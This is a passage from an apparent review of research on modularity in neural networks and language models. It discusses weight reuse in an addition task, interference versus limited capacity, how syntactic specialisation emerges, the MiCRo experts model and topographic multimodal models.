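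The second experiment tested whether the networks would reuse one adder for two separate sums. They received four numbers and had to produce a + b and c + d, with different input and output units for each sum. The table shows their accuracy; guessing would give 1%.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
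| Everything except that module | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The LSTM learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights, and the feedforward network nearly did the same. Giving the LSTM one sum at a time did not change this result.

Csordás and colleagues think a network learns addition separately for two pairs of numbers because routing is difficult. To reuse the same weights, it must bring both pairs to the same place in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. The weights that move the numbers also tend to change their format, so it is easier to learn addition again. On this account, whether a network reuses weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

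A transformer has some of this routing built in. It applies the same weights at every position, and attention moves information between positions, so it doesn't have to learn agreement separately for each place in a sentence. Even so, Csordás and colleagues found poor reuse in a transformer trained on SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into moves ("JUMP JUMP"). They trained it on every kind of command, then fitted a mask over its weights, using examples in which one command never appeared in a combination. Other commands still appeared in combinations, so the examples required all the rules. The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations, which suggests that some of the weights removed by the mask had served only those combinations.

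Grammatical tasks may show low overlap in the units they use because they require different computations, or because the network learned the same computation twice. For example, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found little overlap between the units Gemma uses for Russian and English agreement, but the model might still apply the same rule in both languages.

### Interference and scarce capacity

Other networks have also divided up their work without being told to, and Han and colleagues cite two cases. In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks and found groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. In 2022, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks formed a separate subnetwork for each.

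One explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, because only a few neurons need to be active at a time. Han and colleagues discount this explanation for language models, since nothing in their training penalises activity. They propose instead that specialisation reduces interference. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, make deductions about the suspects, guess their motives and apply some physics to a bullet. If the same neurons carried all of this at once, the signals could corrupt one another. Interference could also affect learning, because an update that improved the model's physics might damage its grammar.

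A toy example shows when separation helps. Suppose tasks A and B each depend on one weight, and each task's loss is the squared distance between the weight and its best value for that task.

| Value that suits A | Value that suits B | Best shared weight | Total loss if shared | Total loss if separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the second row, sharing raises the loss by only 0.02 and frees a weight. If a third task could use that weight to reduce its own loss by more than 0.02, sharing would lower the total loss. Scarce capacity therefore favours sharing, most strongly for tasks with similar needs, while interference favours specialisation.

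Csordás and colleagues found that a network shared more weights between tasks when it ran out of free ones. They trained a feedforward network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and froze the weights that each task used. They reset the first layer for each task, so that it could learn to undo the scrambling and the later layers could reuse the weights that already recognised digits. But the network shared few weights while it still had free ones. The result fits the toy example, though the design almost guarantees the increase in sharing, since a new task has to use old weights once no others are left.

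The double addition result is hard to explain by interference. Two copies of one function don't need conflicting weights, so an update that improved one sum would have improved the other. When the LSTM received the sums one at a time, their signals also had little opportunity to interfere. The network still processed the sums separately, so separate inputs and outputs can be enough to produce separate modules. Han and colleagues' tasks differ in a similar way, since grammar and arithmetic require different kinds of answer.

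Han and colleagues also argue that brains and language models developed under very different pressures, so if both are modular, modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. This is suggestive, but their six models are all transformers trained on human text, which makes them closer to one case than six. The three kinds of reasoning were barely separate in GPT-2, which couldn't do them, and this is the clearest sign that the tasks themselves matter.

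To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train small transformers from scratch on stories and sums, changing one thing at a time:

- **Width.** If scarce capacity drives sharing, narrower models should use more of the same neurons for both.
- **Co-occurrence.** If signals interfere during processing, putting the sums inside the stories should increase separation.
- **Answers.** If inputs and outputs drive separation, giving both kinds of task the same possible answers should reduce it.

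To test whether interference during learning causes neurons to specialise, an experimenter would measure, for each neuron early in training, how often an update that helps the model with sums makes its grammar worse. If interference is the cause, the neurons with the most conflict should later become the most specialised. Comparing existing models of different sizes is a poor substitute, because they also differ in their training data.

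### How syntactic specialisation develops

In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently models' internal activity responded to minimal pairs from various grammatical phenomena over the course of training. Sensitivity to syntax grew gradually and became concentrated in particular layers. Its development also depended on model size and training data.

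The syntax-sensitive neurons overlapped by only 1.49% between training runs with different random seeds. This figure is close to uninformative about whether the runs found different solutions. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two runs could develop equivalent neurons and still show almost no overlap. Matching neurons by their responses instead of their positions in the layer would be a fairer comparison.

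Duan and colleagues describe a phase of rapid specialisation as a "critical period". In biology, the term usually means a window outside which an ability can't develop normally. Rapid change alone doesn't show that such a window exists, and their runs diverged more in late training than in early training, so the early phase doesn't seem to have fixed the outcome. Testing for a critical period requires interfering with the model during the proposed window.

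*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports an intervention of this kind on models that, like BERT, fill in missing words. In these models, some attention heads learn to link words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. This syntactic attention structure appeared abruptly during training, together with a steep drop in loss, and other linguistic abilities followed. By manipulating the structure during training, the researchers showed that the models needed it to develop grammatical ability. Ablation instead tests whether a finished model still needs a structure, and a model may no longer depend on something it needed while learning.

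The structure also competed with other useful traits, which either interference or scarce capacity could explain. Briefly suppressing the structure produced a better model, so the specialisation a model develops may not be the best one available to it.

Whether the structure appears depends on the training data. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed sets of 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 sequences. The structure emerged abruptly with the larger sets. Every run lasted 15,000 steps, so the amount of distinct text mattered, not just the length of training. The structure for the most common grammatical relations appeared at the same critical dataset size, which suggests that the models acquired these relations together.

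The gradual growth that Duan and colleagues found may be compatible with these sudden jumps, because they measured responses to minimal pairs, while the jumps are in where attention heads attend. Specialisation can also continue after a model has learned a rule. Yao and colleagues describe an agreement circuit in Pythia that emerges and then becomes sparser, so the 18 neurons at the end of training may not show how the model first solved the problem.

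### Four experts with assigned subjects

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built the divisions in by hand. Their model, MiCRo, starts from a pretrained language model and has four experts in each layer, called Language, Logic, Social and World after four networks in the human brain. A small network called a router decides which expert handles each token. Training has three stages:

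1. Train only the experts, on a small dataset designed to give each one a start in its own subject.
2. Freeze everything else and train the router on the same dataset.
3. Train the whole model on a large collection of instructions and answers.

The specialisation survived the third stage, which could have erased it. In the finished model based on a one-billion-parameter Llama, the router sends arithmetic to the Logic expert and text about people's feelings to the Social expert. Removing the Logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the Social expert slightly raised them.

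AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing the Language expert, by contrast, lowered performance on every task tested. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that zeroing the top language neurons barely affects reasoning, because those neurons were a tiny set, whereas MiCRo's early layers send most tokens to the Language expert. Without that expert, the model probably can't process the question, which is another instance of the text-only problem.

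*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* compares MiCRo with an ordinary model and with a model that has the same four-way split but no assigned subjects. It reports that MiCRo matched or beat both on four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The Llama versions also behaved more like people in a set of classic psychology experiments.

The way some of the benchmark scores were selected favours MiCRo. For two benchmarks, the researchers also report the best result after removing at most one expert, which is the best of five versions. If all five were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 1.2 points better on average. The researchers gave the other four-way model the same advantage, but they could not give it to an ordinary model, which has no experts to remove. The intact model's scores still show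 that assigned experts need not harm reasoning. None of the four benchmarks isolates grammar as BLiMP does, so they don't show how assigned experts affect formal competence.

MiCRo can also be used to test localisers, because its designers know which expert they trained for which subject. The language localiser, which contrasts sentences with non-words, picked out units in the Language expert, and a contrast for demanding problems mainly picked out the Logic expert. The theory-of-mind contrast failed to find the Social expert, probably because it uses so few examples, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues. The language localiser's success here gives researchers some reason to trust it on ordinary models.

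But MiCRo's modules are not evidence that ordinary models have modules, because its designers chose the four subjects and trained the experts and the router to specialise accordingly. If an ordinary model can reach similar scores without this training, we can't tell from a model's performance how it is organised.

Even a model built with experts may not divide its work by subject. Many recent models have experts with no assigned subjects, included because using only a few for each token saves computation. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere that has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. The researchers recorded which experts handled which kinds of text, fixed a grouping of the experts, and then disabled experts to test that grouping. The test did not support most of the apparent modularity. The router's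 preference for an expert, which is a form of selectivity, was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that expert.

### Placing similar units side by side

Topographic models impose position instead of function. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, and these models imitate that by giving each unit a place on a flat sheet. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, did this for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes text, images and sound. They trained it further on about 4,500 videos with a combined loss:

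total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. For the spatial loss, the researchers take random neighbourhoods on the sheet and measure how strongly each pair of units' activity correlates and how close together the two units are (one divided by the distance). The loss is low when closer pairs are also more correlated.

After this training, the contrast between sentences and non-words identified a language network of 622 units on the sheet. These units strongly preferred sentences, with a d′ of 1.39 (d′ is the gap between two conditions in standard deviations). The d′ was 0.54 for the units that preferred mathematical problems and only 0.15 for the theory-of-mind units.

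The spatial loss had no measurable cost on OmniBench, a test that requires a model to combine images, audio and text.

| Model | All questions | Speech questions |
|---|---|---|
| With the spatial loss | 43.78% | 43.58% |
| Same further training, no spatial loss | 43.70% | 43.84% |
| Original model | 43.35% | 43.06% |

None of the differences from the topographic model is significant. This result is less impressive because the task loss rewarded the model for reproducing the original's outputs. OmniBench also doesn't test grammar separately, so it could miss a small loss of formal competence.

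Rathi and colleagues and Deb and colleagues built earlier topographic language models in 2025. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, both groups trained their models from scratch, which made them less capable than a pretrained model, and put each layer on its own sheet, which prevented clusters from spanning several layers. Some earlier topographic models of vision also lost accuracy or matched brain recordings less well.

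The clusters can affect what the model does. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part that processes images reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on identifying bodies, scenes and objects. However, a version trained without the spatial loss matched human responses in the visual regions about equally well. The selectivity therefore didn't depend on the sheet, and the spatial loss mostly grouped similar units together. A corresponding test for language would suppress the 622 units and run BLiMP, then do the same with the language-selective units of the version without a spatial loss.

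In an ordinary transformer, a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary, so a language cluster on a topographic sheet is no reason to expect one in Llama 3 8B.
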